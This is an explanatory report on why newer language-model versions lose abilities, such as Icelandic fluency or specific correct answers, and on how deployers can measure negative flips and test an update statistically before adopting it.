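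The benefit varied considerably. On a set of reading questions, the best version of replay raised the average only from 73.1% to 74.1%. Choosing words by their part of speech, which K and colleagues present as an improvement, did barely better than choosing them at random. The model was a classifier that does not write text, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

Merging averages the weights of the old and new models. In the toy case with one weight, averaging *w* = 1 and *w* = 2 gives 1.5, the same result as training on half old data. With a spare weight, merging does worse than replay. The average of the old model (*w* = 1, *v* = 0) and the new one (*w* = 1.5, *v* = 0.5) has an old loss of 0.06 and a new loss of 0.25, while training with replay would have brought both to zero. Replay does better because training can search for weights that suit both kinds of data, rather than being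 limited to a compromise between two finished models. This is consistent with the results of Thede and colleagues, whose merged models lost some of the new skill whenever they kept more of the old ones.

### Models that never learned the ability

None of these remedies applies directly to a model that a company trains from scratch, because it has nothing to forget. But in the toy case, the final weight is 2 − *r* wherever training starts. A model that has forgotten Icelandic can therefore make the same mistakes as one that was trained on too little of it.

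The amount of Icelandic in the training data can shrink while the total grows. If an old model trained on 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1% were Icelandic, and its successor trains on 15 trillion, of which 0.03% are, the amount of Icelandic falls from 10 billion tokens to 4.5 billion.

A company may cause such a drop unintentionally. Developers filter web pages to remove spam and poor writing, and a filter tuned on English may work poorly on other languages. If it keeps 90% of English pages and 40% of Icelandic ones, Icelandic's share of the training data falls by more than half. Adding a large amount of computer code also lowers the share of every human language, even if the developer removes no Icelandic pages.

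Shares of the training data matter because training minimizes the average loss over all of it. If English makes up 90% of the data and Icelandic 0.1%, reducing the English loss by 0.001 counts as much as reducing the Icelandic loss by 0.9. A model with plenty of capacity can improve on both, but training a small model uses its limited capacity where it reduces the average loss most, which is rarely on Icelandic.

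Tokenizers, which divide text into tokens, can reduce a language's share further. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in all three model families they tested. Ten billion tokens of Greek therefore contain about as many words as four billion tokens of English. A token limit on answers also cuts Greek off after fewer words, which can make a model look less capable than it is.

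Companies often make smaller models by distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers or probabilities of a larger one. The training covers only what the developer's prompts bring out of the larger model. If the prompts contain no Icelandic, the small model has no direct way to learn the larger model's Icelandic.

To study the effect of capacity, Chang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models on over 250 languages for *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2024). Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped languages with little text of their own, at best about as much as adding 33% more text in the same language. Text in related languages helped most. Adding too much made the models worse in all languages, probably because they ran out of capacity. The largest model had 45 million weights, far fewer than current chatbots have.

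Later studies of larger models suggest that adding languages need not reduce quality. For *ATLAS* (2025), Longpre and colleagues did 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion weights. They estimate that a developer can double the number of languages without losing quality by making the model 1.18 times as large and using 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then needs only 83% as much text as before, because training on one language also improves the model's performance in others. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Foroutan and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion weights on between 25 and 400 languages. They found no significant decline in performance as the number of languages grew, provided that each language had enough text.

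These results suggest that a new model can cover more languages without losing ability in Icelandic. The main risks are too little text and too small a model. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' 2026 comparison of mathematics scores, the disadvantage of languages with little text was also greatest in small models.

### Why most public cases remain unexplained

Any of these causes could explain Miðeind's experience that newer versions of Claude were worse at Icelandic. The newer models may have been trained on less Icelandic, a different tokenizer may have handled it less well, or post-training focused on programming may have damaged an ability the models had after pretraining. The same causes could explain GPT-5.2's poor Gaelic grammar, as could a lower default level of reasoning.

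People outside a company usually cannot tell which of these explanations is correct. Labs rarely reveal how much text in each language they used to train a commercial model, how they filtered it, or whether they trained a new version starting from an old one. They also do not release the intermediate versions. Even OpenAI did not isolate a single cause in its account of the GPT-4o update.

A lab could narrow down the cause of a lost ability with a fairly inexpensive test, by giving the base model, before any post-training, a few Icelandic examples in the prompt and asking it to continue. If the base model wrote well and the finished model did not, post-training would be the likely cause, and replay or different examples might fix it. If the base model also wrote badly, the lab would have to examine the pretraining data, the tokenizer and the model's size, which are much more expensive to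 change. Repeating the test on versions saved during post-training would show when the damage occurred.

Outside researchers can run the first of these tests when a developer releases both the base model and the finished one. The study of Cohere's Command R, for example, compared the base model's choice of language before and after fine-tuning on English. Only the companies that make Claude and GPT can run the test on those models.

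## Answers lost between versions of open models

People outside a company can rarely learn why an update removed an ability, but if they can run both versions, they can count the questions that only the old one answers correctly. Open-weight models allow this because anyone who has downloaded an old version can keep it. The losses are often much larger than one would expect from the change in the average score.

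### Counting negative flips

The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. On a 1,000-question test, a new version could lose 60 of the old one's correct answers but correctly answer 110 questions that the old one missed.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
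| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The average score rises by 5 points, while the negative flip rate is 60/800, or 7.5%.

Some papers divide by a different total. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the measure for image recognition and divided by all the items, which gives 6% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. In the example, 60 of the new version's 150 errors (40%) are ones the old version did not make.

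Some negative flips appear even without a deliberate change to the model. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right about 78.3% of the images, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same effect in BERT, an early language model. Across four tasks, retraining it with a different random seed turned 2.3% to 4.2% of all items from right to wrong, though its accuracy hardly changed. On one of those tasks, switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of items, eight times the net gain.

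### Rates in Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared six pairs of open-weight models released between July 2023 and April 2025. The models were tested on MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K and MATH (school-level and harder mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (writing short programs). They ran at temperature 0, so each model always chose its most probable token.

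The table gives negative flip rates for five pairs, with the change in average score in brackets. Sheng and Lu leave the sixth pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, out of their tables of rates because they treat it as a special case, Llama 3 being so much stronger.

| Test | Qwen2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% (+2.1) | 29.1% (−0.6) | 28.3% (+1.8) | 27.4% (+8.2) | 24.7% (+14.2) |
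| GPQA | 41.5% (+4.5) | 29.4% (+1.1) | 30.2% (+1.3) | 44.9% (+2.5) | 47.2% (+7.6) |
| GSM8K | 2.6% (+3.1) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) |
| MATH | 5.2% (+7.5) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |
| HumanEval | 12.0% (+1.2) | 19.8% (+6.1) | 23.3% (+13.0) | 10.4% (+6.1) | 25.4% (+18.3) |
| MBPP | 13.5% (+2.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) | 14.0% (+9.4) | 11.7% (+8.5) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

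The average score rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but in all 30 the new version missed some questions that the old one had answered correctly. Mistral's score on MATH rose by 1.8 points even though the new version missed 248 of the 449 questions that the old one had answered correctly.

Some of the lost answers were to easy questions. One GSM8K problem concerns a teacher who gives five dance classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated 33 classes a week. Qwen3 calculated 13 because it included only one class per weekday, but the rest of its arithmetic was correct.

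The multiple-choice rates look worse than they are, because a model can lose an answer that it had only guessed. Sheng and Lu had the models choose an option without any reasoning, and Qwen2.5 got just 33% of the GPQA questions right, when guessing among four options would give 25%. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) offers a correction. If a model that doesn't know the answer picks evenly among *k* options, its lucky guesses are as common as its choices of any one wrong option. With accuracy *a* before the update and *b* after it, the share of all questions that flip from right to wrong by luck is

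(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*).

The formula predicts flips on 14.0% of GPQA questions for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and the observed share was 13.6%. For the other four pairs, it also predicts at least as many flips as Sheng and Lu observed, so the GPQA results are not evidence of lost knowledge. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, which makes lucky guesses rarer. The formula predicts flips on about 4% of those questions for the two Qwen models, but the observed share was 12%.

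Another reason the programming rates are uncertain is that HumanEval has only 164 problems, and each pair of models produced between 10 and 17 negative flips on it.

### Separating change from chance

If a model run at a temperature above 0 had an 80% chance of getting each question right, it would appear to lose about 20% of its correct answers when tested a second time, even though the model hadn't changed.

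Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness, but the test then detects only changes in the most probable answer. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 95% to 55%, the test records no loss, though users would now see a wrong answer almost half the time. A drop from 51% to 49% can change the most probable answer, and the test then records a loss that users would barely notice.

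In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3, 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, repeating each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Cacioli borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. It divides the change in a score by its typical measurement error and counts the change as real if the ratio is above 1.96.

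By this standard, Llama 3.1 was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 was better on 15.3% and worse on 12.7%. Cacioli then compared the Llama results with a single run at temperature 0. Counting gains and losses together, the single run missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%), and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were not reliable (25%).

Some questions pass Cacioli's threshold too easily. The threshold uses one measurement error for the whole test, so a change of two answers out of ten counts as real. If an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, its score on that question would differ by two or more in about half of all repeat tests. But many of the changes were far larger. On half of the Qwen questions that changed, the new version got at least nine more or nine fewer answers right out of ten.

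Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many losses chance could produce. Qwen lost 254 answers, fewer than the 299 that shuffling allowed. Those losses can still be real, because the check seems to test only whether losses outnumber gains. Shuffling would by itself count about half of the 560 changed questions, or 280, as losses.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested commercial models and took many more samples. They ran 900 questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning on. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they shuffled individual answers between versions, they almost never found a change by this standard.

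GPT-5.5 scored higher on average than GPT-5.4 on all three of Xu and Wu's tests, but it was reliably worse on 5.0% of the knowledge questions, 6.0% of the mathematics problems and 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks. The rates in everyday use may be lower, because Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models.

They also checked what a single run would have found, using one randomly chosen answer per version. Across nine comparisons, this produced 175 negative flips. Of these, 87 were real losses, 26 were on questions where the versions performed about equally, 8 were on questions where the new version was better, and the rest were unclear. The single run missed 115 of the 202 real losses. A single run may give a fair idea of how much an update changed, but it doesn't reliably identify which answers were lost.

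### Other tasks and larger models

All of Sheng and Lu's main comparisons used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and they switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The rates they found may not apply to the much larger reasoning models behind commercial chatbots. Xu and Wu's results show that those models lose answers too, and two other studies found losses on tasks with no simple right answer.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade the relevance of search results from 0 to 3 and compared the grades with people's. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, 28.0% of the grades went from right to wrong. The paper describes this as a share of the old model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades. Agreement with people fell from 56% to 36% on one set of searches and from 60% to 39% on another, which is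 more than losing 28% of the correct grades could explain. The new model therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades that the old model got right.

Much of that may be a change in how strictly the model grades. Its scores still correlated with people's almost as well as before (0.56, down from 0.61, on one set and 0.54, down from 0.55, on the other). Prompting the model to work through a list of questions about each passage reduced the loss from 28.0% to 11.5%. Small updates lost far fewer correct grades. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong.

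*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested three snapshots of GPT-4o and three 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3. It reports that models got worse at meeting a requirement in 22.9% of cases, and that large drops were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt did not mention. After one GPT-4o update, for example, the model was 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A deployer who had never needed to ask for such answers would have had no prompt instruction to preserve them.

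None of these studies tested a low-resource language. Speakers of Icelandic or Irish can count negative flips the same way, but raw rates could mislead them because models tend to score lower in these languages. The GPQA results show that when a model scores low on a multiple-choice test, many of the lost answers were lucky guesses.

### Predicting which answers an update will lose

A deployer who knew which answers were at risk could have a person check them. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in the models' calculations, starting with confidence. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigns to the option it chooses in a multiple-choice test, or the average log probability of the tokens in a longer answer.

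They scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen lost answer as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the range across the five pairs.

| Test | Low confidence in the new version | Low confidence in the old version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82–0.85 | 0.74–0.84 |
| GPQA | 0.65–0.74 | 0.65–0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.68 |
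| MATH | 0.57–0.68 | 0.55–0.70 |
| HumanEval | 0.42–0.80 | 0.44–0.64 |
| MBPP | 0.62–0.79 | 0.48–0.70 |

Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence works best in multiple choice because the result depends on one decision, and confidence measures how close that decision was. A mathematical solution or a program depends on many decisions, and one bad one can ruin it. For example, a model writing a program of 200 tokens might give 199 of them a probability of 99% and the other, which decides whether the program works, a probability of 50%. The average probability per token would be 98.7%, compared with 99.0% for a program with no doubtful token, so the average barely reflects the 50% risk of failure. Sheng and Lu present this explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

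Comparing the two versions sometimes helped where confidence did not. Likelihood drift, a sign based on this comparison, measures how much more probability the new version assigns to its own answer than the old version does. Adding it to confidence improved the predictions for three of the five pairs on MATH and HumanEval and for four on MBPP. No sign was best in every case, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

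Predicting losses is harder in practice, because a deployer usually doesn't know which of the old version's answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included questions the old version had got wrong, the new version's confidence scored lower as a predictor of losses on MMLU-Pro, falling to between 0.59 and 0.63. The new version also has low confidence on questions that neither version can answer, and going back to the old version doesn't help with those.

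### Sending risky requests to the old version

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This recovers some lost answers but gives up others that only the new version gets right. In the example of 1,000 questions, sending back a random 100 would on average recover 6 answers and give up 11. To break even, the warning sign would have to flag lost answers at almost twice the rate of gained ones.

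They highlight three cases.

| Update and test | Lost answers recovered using a comparison of versions | Lost answers recovered using the new version's confidence | Change in score using the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma case shows a clear gain, and it is small. The old version recovered 5 of 17 lost answers, and the net improvement was about three programming problems. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so the gain might not appear on new problems. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

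To compare versions, routing has to run both models on every request and use internal probabilities that many commercial providers don't reveal. It also stops working once the provider retires the old version.

### Training a new version to keep old answers

Developers can instead train the new version to match the old one's correct answers. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for differing from the old network and made it larger for images the old network had recognized correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the answers of many networks reduced flips further, to 1.70%, but the combined system had about sixteen times as many weights.

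Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, adapted the idea to language models that write text. They trained one adapter on an old base model and another on a new one, both for the same task. They then copied the new model's adapter and trained the copy further on the same examples. This training pulled the copy's next-token probabilities toward the new model's when it predicted the token correctly and toward the old model's when it did not. The finished system needs only the new model and the extra adapter, so the old model can be retired.

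The results depended on how similar the two models were. The table compares an ordinary adapter with the compatibility adapter on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Negative flips are given as a share of all items.

| Update and test | Negative flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → 2, HellaSwag | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
| Llama 1 → 2, GSM8K | 8.5% → 7.6% | 33.1% → 36.7% |
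| Phi 1.5 → 2, HellaSwag | 3.1% → 3.3% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2, GSM8K | 5.9% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 50.7% |
| Phi 1 → 1.5, GSM8K | 2.0% → 2.0% | 30.0% → 27.0% |

The largest reduction in lost answers was about 40%, on HellaSwag with Llama. Part of this probably comes from higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to lose an answer. But total errors fell by only about 24%, so the adapter seems to have protected old answers beyond reducing errors overall. It helped least with Phi 1, which solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems and so had few correct answers to preserve.

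The method protects one task at a time and requires training examples for that task. Echterhoff and colleagues did not test it on updates that change the tokenizer, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3. They warn that the adapter could also pass on the old model's biases.

Later work has extended the idea mostly outside chatbots. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to maintain the gap between a network's score for the right answer and its scores for the others, so that small changes are less likely to cause a mistake. Its tests were all on image recognition. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) trains a model to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many correct answers it gives up. Neither paper trains a general-purpose chatbot to keep its predecessor's answers, and Echterhoff and colleagues did so only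 for separate tasks.

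## Testing an update before adopting it

Most deployers cannot influence how a provider trains its next model, but they can check which behaviors it has lost before releasing it to users. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for this centered on a gate, a rule that withholds a new version from users until it meets standards the deployer has set.

### Contracts, risk categories and gates

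The deployer first writes a production contract, which lists the behaviors the product needs and a measurable standard for each. It then collects test prompts and sorts them into risk categories, each covering one way the product could fail. At every update, a compatibility gate compares the new version's score in each category with the contract. If any category falls short, the update is held for review, even if the average score is good.

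Chishti and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes code for servers. Its contract requires more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured data to be correctly formatted, and all code to pass every security check. A new version that broke the format even once would go to review. The deployer could then rewrite the prompt, change the surrounding software or switch to a fallback model, and run the tests again.

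Tests can keep an update from reaching users only if the deployer decides when to switch versions. If the provider points a model alias to a new version or changes its serving software, users get the new behavior at once, so the deployer has to run the tests regularly to detect changes after they happen.

The evidence for the method is limited. The researchers tried only 25 prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Database and login code mostly held up across versions, but tasks that required structured data often went wrong. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. An average over all the prompts could have hidden this pattern, which supports testing by category.

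However, the paper gives no pass rates, and the researchers did not use a gate to accept or block a real update. The trial therefore can't show how often gates would stop harmful or harmless updates. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

Such thresholds can easily give the wrong result. A model that passes 95% of database tests in the long run has only a 44% chance of scoring above 95% on a set of 100, so the gate in the example would block it more often than not, even if nothing had changed. On the other hand, a model that breaks the format once in 200 replies would have a 61% chance of a perfect score on 100 prompts.

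### Preparing a test in Icelandic

Suppose a public office in Iceland uses an AI assistant to answer questions about benefits and draft letters to residents. The provider has released a new version and will soon retire the old one.

The staff first write down the behaviors they rely on. Some are already in the system prompt, such as replying in the resident's language. Others are things the old version did without being told, such as explaining a legal term in plain words. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that an update is more likely to break these unrequested behaviors, so they need particular attention. A simple way to find them is to read a few dozen of the old version's good answers.

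Next, the staff collect real requests, remove personal details and ask native speakers to write down what a good answer must contain. Translated questions could introduce errors like those in other Icelandic tests, but using text originally written in Icelandic doesn't rule out errors either. In one test that *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* examined, some sentences that were supposed to contain a grammatical error were correct.

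Native speakers also grade the answers, without knowing which version produced them. They need a shared scale, such as the one *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) used for Estonian. A text scored 3 if a fluent speaker could have written it, 2 if it had one or two odd wordings or grammar mistakes, and 1 if it had several but still resembled Estonian.

Even careful graders can disagree about whether a model's answer is correct. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced the model behind a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. In one test question, someone with a retired husband asked whether a cap on benefits applied to them. The model wrongly said no, and one of three graders misread the rules and marked the answer correct. The graders discussed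 such cases and agreed on rules for grading later ones.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests at least 100 test items for an early-stage product and more for riskier ones. The office writes 400 and divides them by language and task. *CASPER* (2026) also favors tracking regressions by groups of related items, because a single item is too small a unit and the overall score is too coarse.

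The staff run both versions at least three times on every item because Cacioli recommends three or more samples as a cheap improvement on a single run. They also compare the old version's runs with one another to see how much the outputs vary when the model hasn't changed.

Before they look at any results, the staff set three thresholds, because it is tempting to excuse a failure afterwards:

- The new version must not be significantly worse in any category.
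- The results must rule out an overall loss of more than 3 percentage points.
- The assistant must never invent a benefit or a deadline.

The rule for categories protects small groups. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that limits on serious failures should hold for each affected group, because a system can meet them on average while failing one group much more often. The rule against inventions is hard to verify, because even if none of 400 answers contains an invention, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%.

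The staff also have to decide how strictly to score format. When Xu and Wu scored instruction-following strictly, GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 points worse than GPT-5.5. When they ignored superficial differences in format, the gap was 0.04 points. Strict scoring makes sense for an answer that another program has to parse, but a resident reading a letter may not notice these differences.

### Telling a loss from chance

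Suppose one run gives these results.

| Category | Items | Old version right | New version right | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in Icelandic | 160 | 146 | 148 | 6 | 8 |
| Letters in Icelandic | 80 | 72 | 60 | 14 | 2 |
| Questions in Polish | 100 | 90 | 91 | 3 | 4 |
| Passing urgent cases to staff | 60 | 52 | 53 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 360 | 352 | 24 | 16 |

The overall score has fallen from 90% to 88%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this. It uses only the 40 items on which the versions differ, because the other 360 show nothing about which is better. If neither version were better overall, each of the 40 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

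*z* = (lost − gained)/√(lost + gained) = (24 − 16)/√40 ≈ 1.3.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which happens by chance 5% of the time. Chance produces a value of at least 1.3 in either direction about 20% of the time, so the staff cannot rule out chance as the cause of this drop. With 1,600 items in the same proportions, there would be 96 losses and 64 gains, and *z* would be 32/√160, or about 2.5. Chance produces a value that extreme only about 1% of the time.

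This is called a paired test because both versions answer the same questions. If the staff treated 90% and 88% as scores on two unrelated sets of questions, *z* would be 0.9 with 400 questions and 1.8 with 1,600, so even the larger test would miss the drop. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models. In the median case, the paired test needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired test.

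The 95% confidence interval for the office's result runs from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 1.1, so the drop could be due to chance, but the staff also can't rule out a loss of more than 3 points. With 1,600 items and the same measured drop, the interval would run from a loss of 3.5 points to a loss of 0.5. The new version would then be clearly worse, and the interval would still extend slightly past the 3-point threshold.

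A deployer can estimate in advance how small a loss its test could find. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time. If a share *d* of *n* items changes between right and wrong, this difference is

2.8 × √(*d*/*n*).

When an update changes the results on 10% of test items, the smallest detectable loss is 4.4 percentage points with 400 items and 2.2 points with 1,600. Halving the detectable loss therefore takes four times as many items.

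The total also hides a clear failure in letters, where the new version lost 14 items and gained 2. For counts this small, the exact version of McNemar's test is safer because it calculates the odds of the coin tosses directly. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used it to compare a Yiddish model with Llama. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 is 0.42%. Testing four categories raises the chance of a false alarm, but even multiplied by four the figure is only 1.7%, so the new version fails the gate.

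Running 400 questions four times is not equivalent to running 1,600 different questions, because a model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand it every time. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) points out that McNemar's test wrongly treats repeated results from one task as independent. The staff should instead average the runs of each question for each model version and compare the 400 pairs of averages with a paired *t*-test. Extra runs make each average more reliable, but testing whether the loss extends to other requests requires new questions.

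### Retuning, rollout and a way back

The office should try to fix the letters before it rejects the new version, since the old prompt may suit it badly. Casey and colleagues found that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B often failed to produce the format their product required, but adding examples to the prompt quickly solved this. They also tried to improve the answers of another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by rewriting the prompt by hand, with Amazon's own tool and with an automatic optimizer, but none of these gave a clear overall improvement.

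A new prompt can also make results worse. When Commey added general rules to the prompt of a small Qwen model that had to answer from documents and cite them, the number of answers that passed fell from 26 to 9 out of 30. So after changing the prompt to improve the letters, the office has to test every category again. It should also tune the prompt on letters outside the 80-letter test set, because a prompt adjusted to fit the test letters would score better on them than on new ones.

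If the new version then passes, the staff can send it copies of live requests without showing residents its answers, which engineers call shadow testing. After that, they can assign it a random 5% of conversations, or 50 a day if the office handles 1,000. If the share of residents who give up and ask for a person doubled from 2% to 4%, the office would need about 500 conversations with the new version, or ten days, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A trial like this can reveal problems the staff did not think to test for, as when a company found that more French callers hung up on a newer voice model.

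The staff should keep the old version and its prompt ready so they can switch back quickly. This works only until the old version is retired, so they also need a second model that has passed the same tests. Their software must report errors clearly, too. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) describes an app for identifying dog breeds that mishandled the error from a retired model and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

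The tests remain useful after the switch. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change substantially. Abbas and colleagues suggest adding new questions each time, which helps when residents start asking about new topics.

### Automatic graders

Running two versions three times each on 400 items produces 2,400 answers. Commey roughly estimates that grading 1,000 answers costs at least $1,000 with human graders and $10 to $50 with a language model, so automatic grading is tempting.

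Even in English, it can hide much of a loss. Casey and colleagues checked their best automatic grader against human judgments on customer-service questions. It accepted 37 of 40 correct answers, but also 5 of 14 wrong ones. If a grader accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, a true loss of *L* points appears as

(*s* − *f*) × *L*.

With these rates, a loss of 10 points would look like a loss of 5.7. The formula assumes that the grader makes the same errors with both versions. That may not hold if the grader is related to one of them, because language models tend to overrate their own text.

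Automatic graders can be much less reliable in languages with little text. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared automatic graders with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Their scores had a correlation of 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence, and 0.16 for whether the text was proper Bashkir. The last figure is low enough to be chance. On that criterion, the graders rated a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, above a much larger Yandex model, while the speakers rated the Yandex model higher.

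*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's grades with a human's on 1,238 answers. On two of four criteria, Gemini's average score was about ten times the human's, and the two agreed only slightly more often than chance. On a third, Gemini's average was twice the human's, but the two ranked the answers in much the same order (a correlation of 0.88). Scores like those on the third criterion could help to compare two versions of a model, but an office that required a minimum score would let through answers that a speaker of the language would reject.

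Researchers often skip the check that would reveal such errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviewed 33 papers that used automatic graders in multilingual settings. Eight did not compare the grader's results with human judgments or known correct answers, and three of those eight graded text in low-resource languages. Another paper describes a grader that was built for five languages but checked against human judgments only in English.

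The Icelandic office could have people grade one run and use an automatic grader for the others, after checking the grader on answers from both versions of the model. A simple program, rather than a language model, can check whether a reply is in Icelandic or contains the right telephone number.

### What deployers and labs do in practice

Many deployers test much less than this. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products. About 70% left testing to developers as a side task, and 26% had no explicit criteria. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied instead on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Developers interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) often changed a prompt and read a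 handful of answers to get a "feel" for the effect, though some used formal tests when more was at stake.

Kim studied 5,139 changes to public code on GitHub between 2024 and 2026 to see how developers responded when a model was retired. An estimated 82% of migrations from retired models came after the shutdown date, when developers could no longer compare the two versions. Of these late changes, 40% were repairs, and 45% looked planned and mentioned no failure. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its interfaces, only about 14% of developers' changes came late.

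Only 4.5% of the developers' descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, and 11% of the changes added a line of testing code. Some developers may have tested without recording it, and public code includes many hobby projects. Even so, most of these developers seem to have changed the model's name without testing the new model.

Careful deployers can still neglect smaller languages. Verint's system supports several languages, but Casey and colleagues tested the candidate models only in English. They considered the two models they chose suitable for the other languages because one's training covered 119 languages and the other's more than 200. They also cited one model's good translation results. Neither the language counts nor the translation results show how well the models answer a customer's question in a particular language.

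Labs' own tests may not fill this gap. When a lab releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists multilingual work among the areas tested and describes the model as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 "across the board". An Icelandic deployer can't tell from a general statement like this whether the model's Icelandic improved.

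OpenAI was more specific about GPT-4o in 2024, when it worked with outside researchers to test the model in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. They translated two existing benchmarks and wrote small new reading tests for three of the languages. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had narrowed the performance gap between these languages and English. Deployers who consult a system card should check whether it names their language and whether the tests required the model to write in that language or only choose an answer.

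### Sharing the cost

Small communities could reasonably object that they don't have time for all this. If two people each spend two minutes on every answer, grading both versions once on 400 items takes about 53 hours of their combined time. Writing the items takes longer, and a provider may release another version within months.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that deployers can often reuse task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules, but need new evidence about the new model's answers. At the next update, the office would have to grade only the new version's 400 answers, which takes about 27 hours. It should mix in some answers it has already graded, to check that its graders have not become stricter or more lenient.

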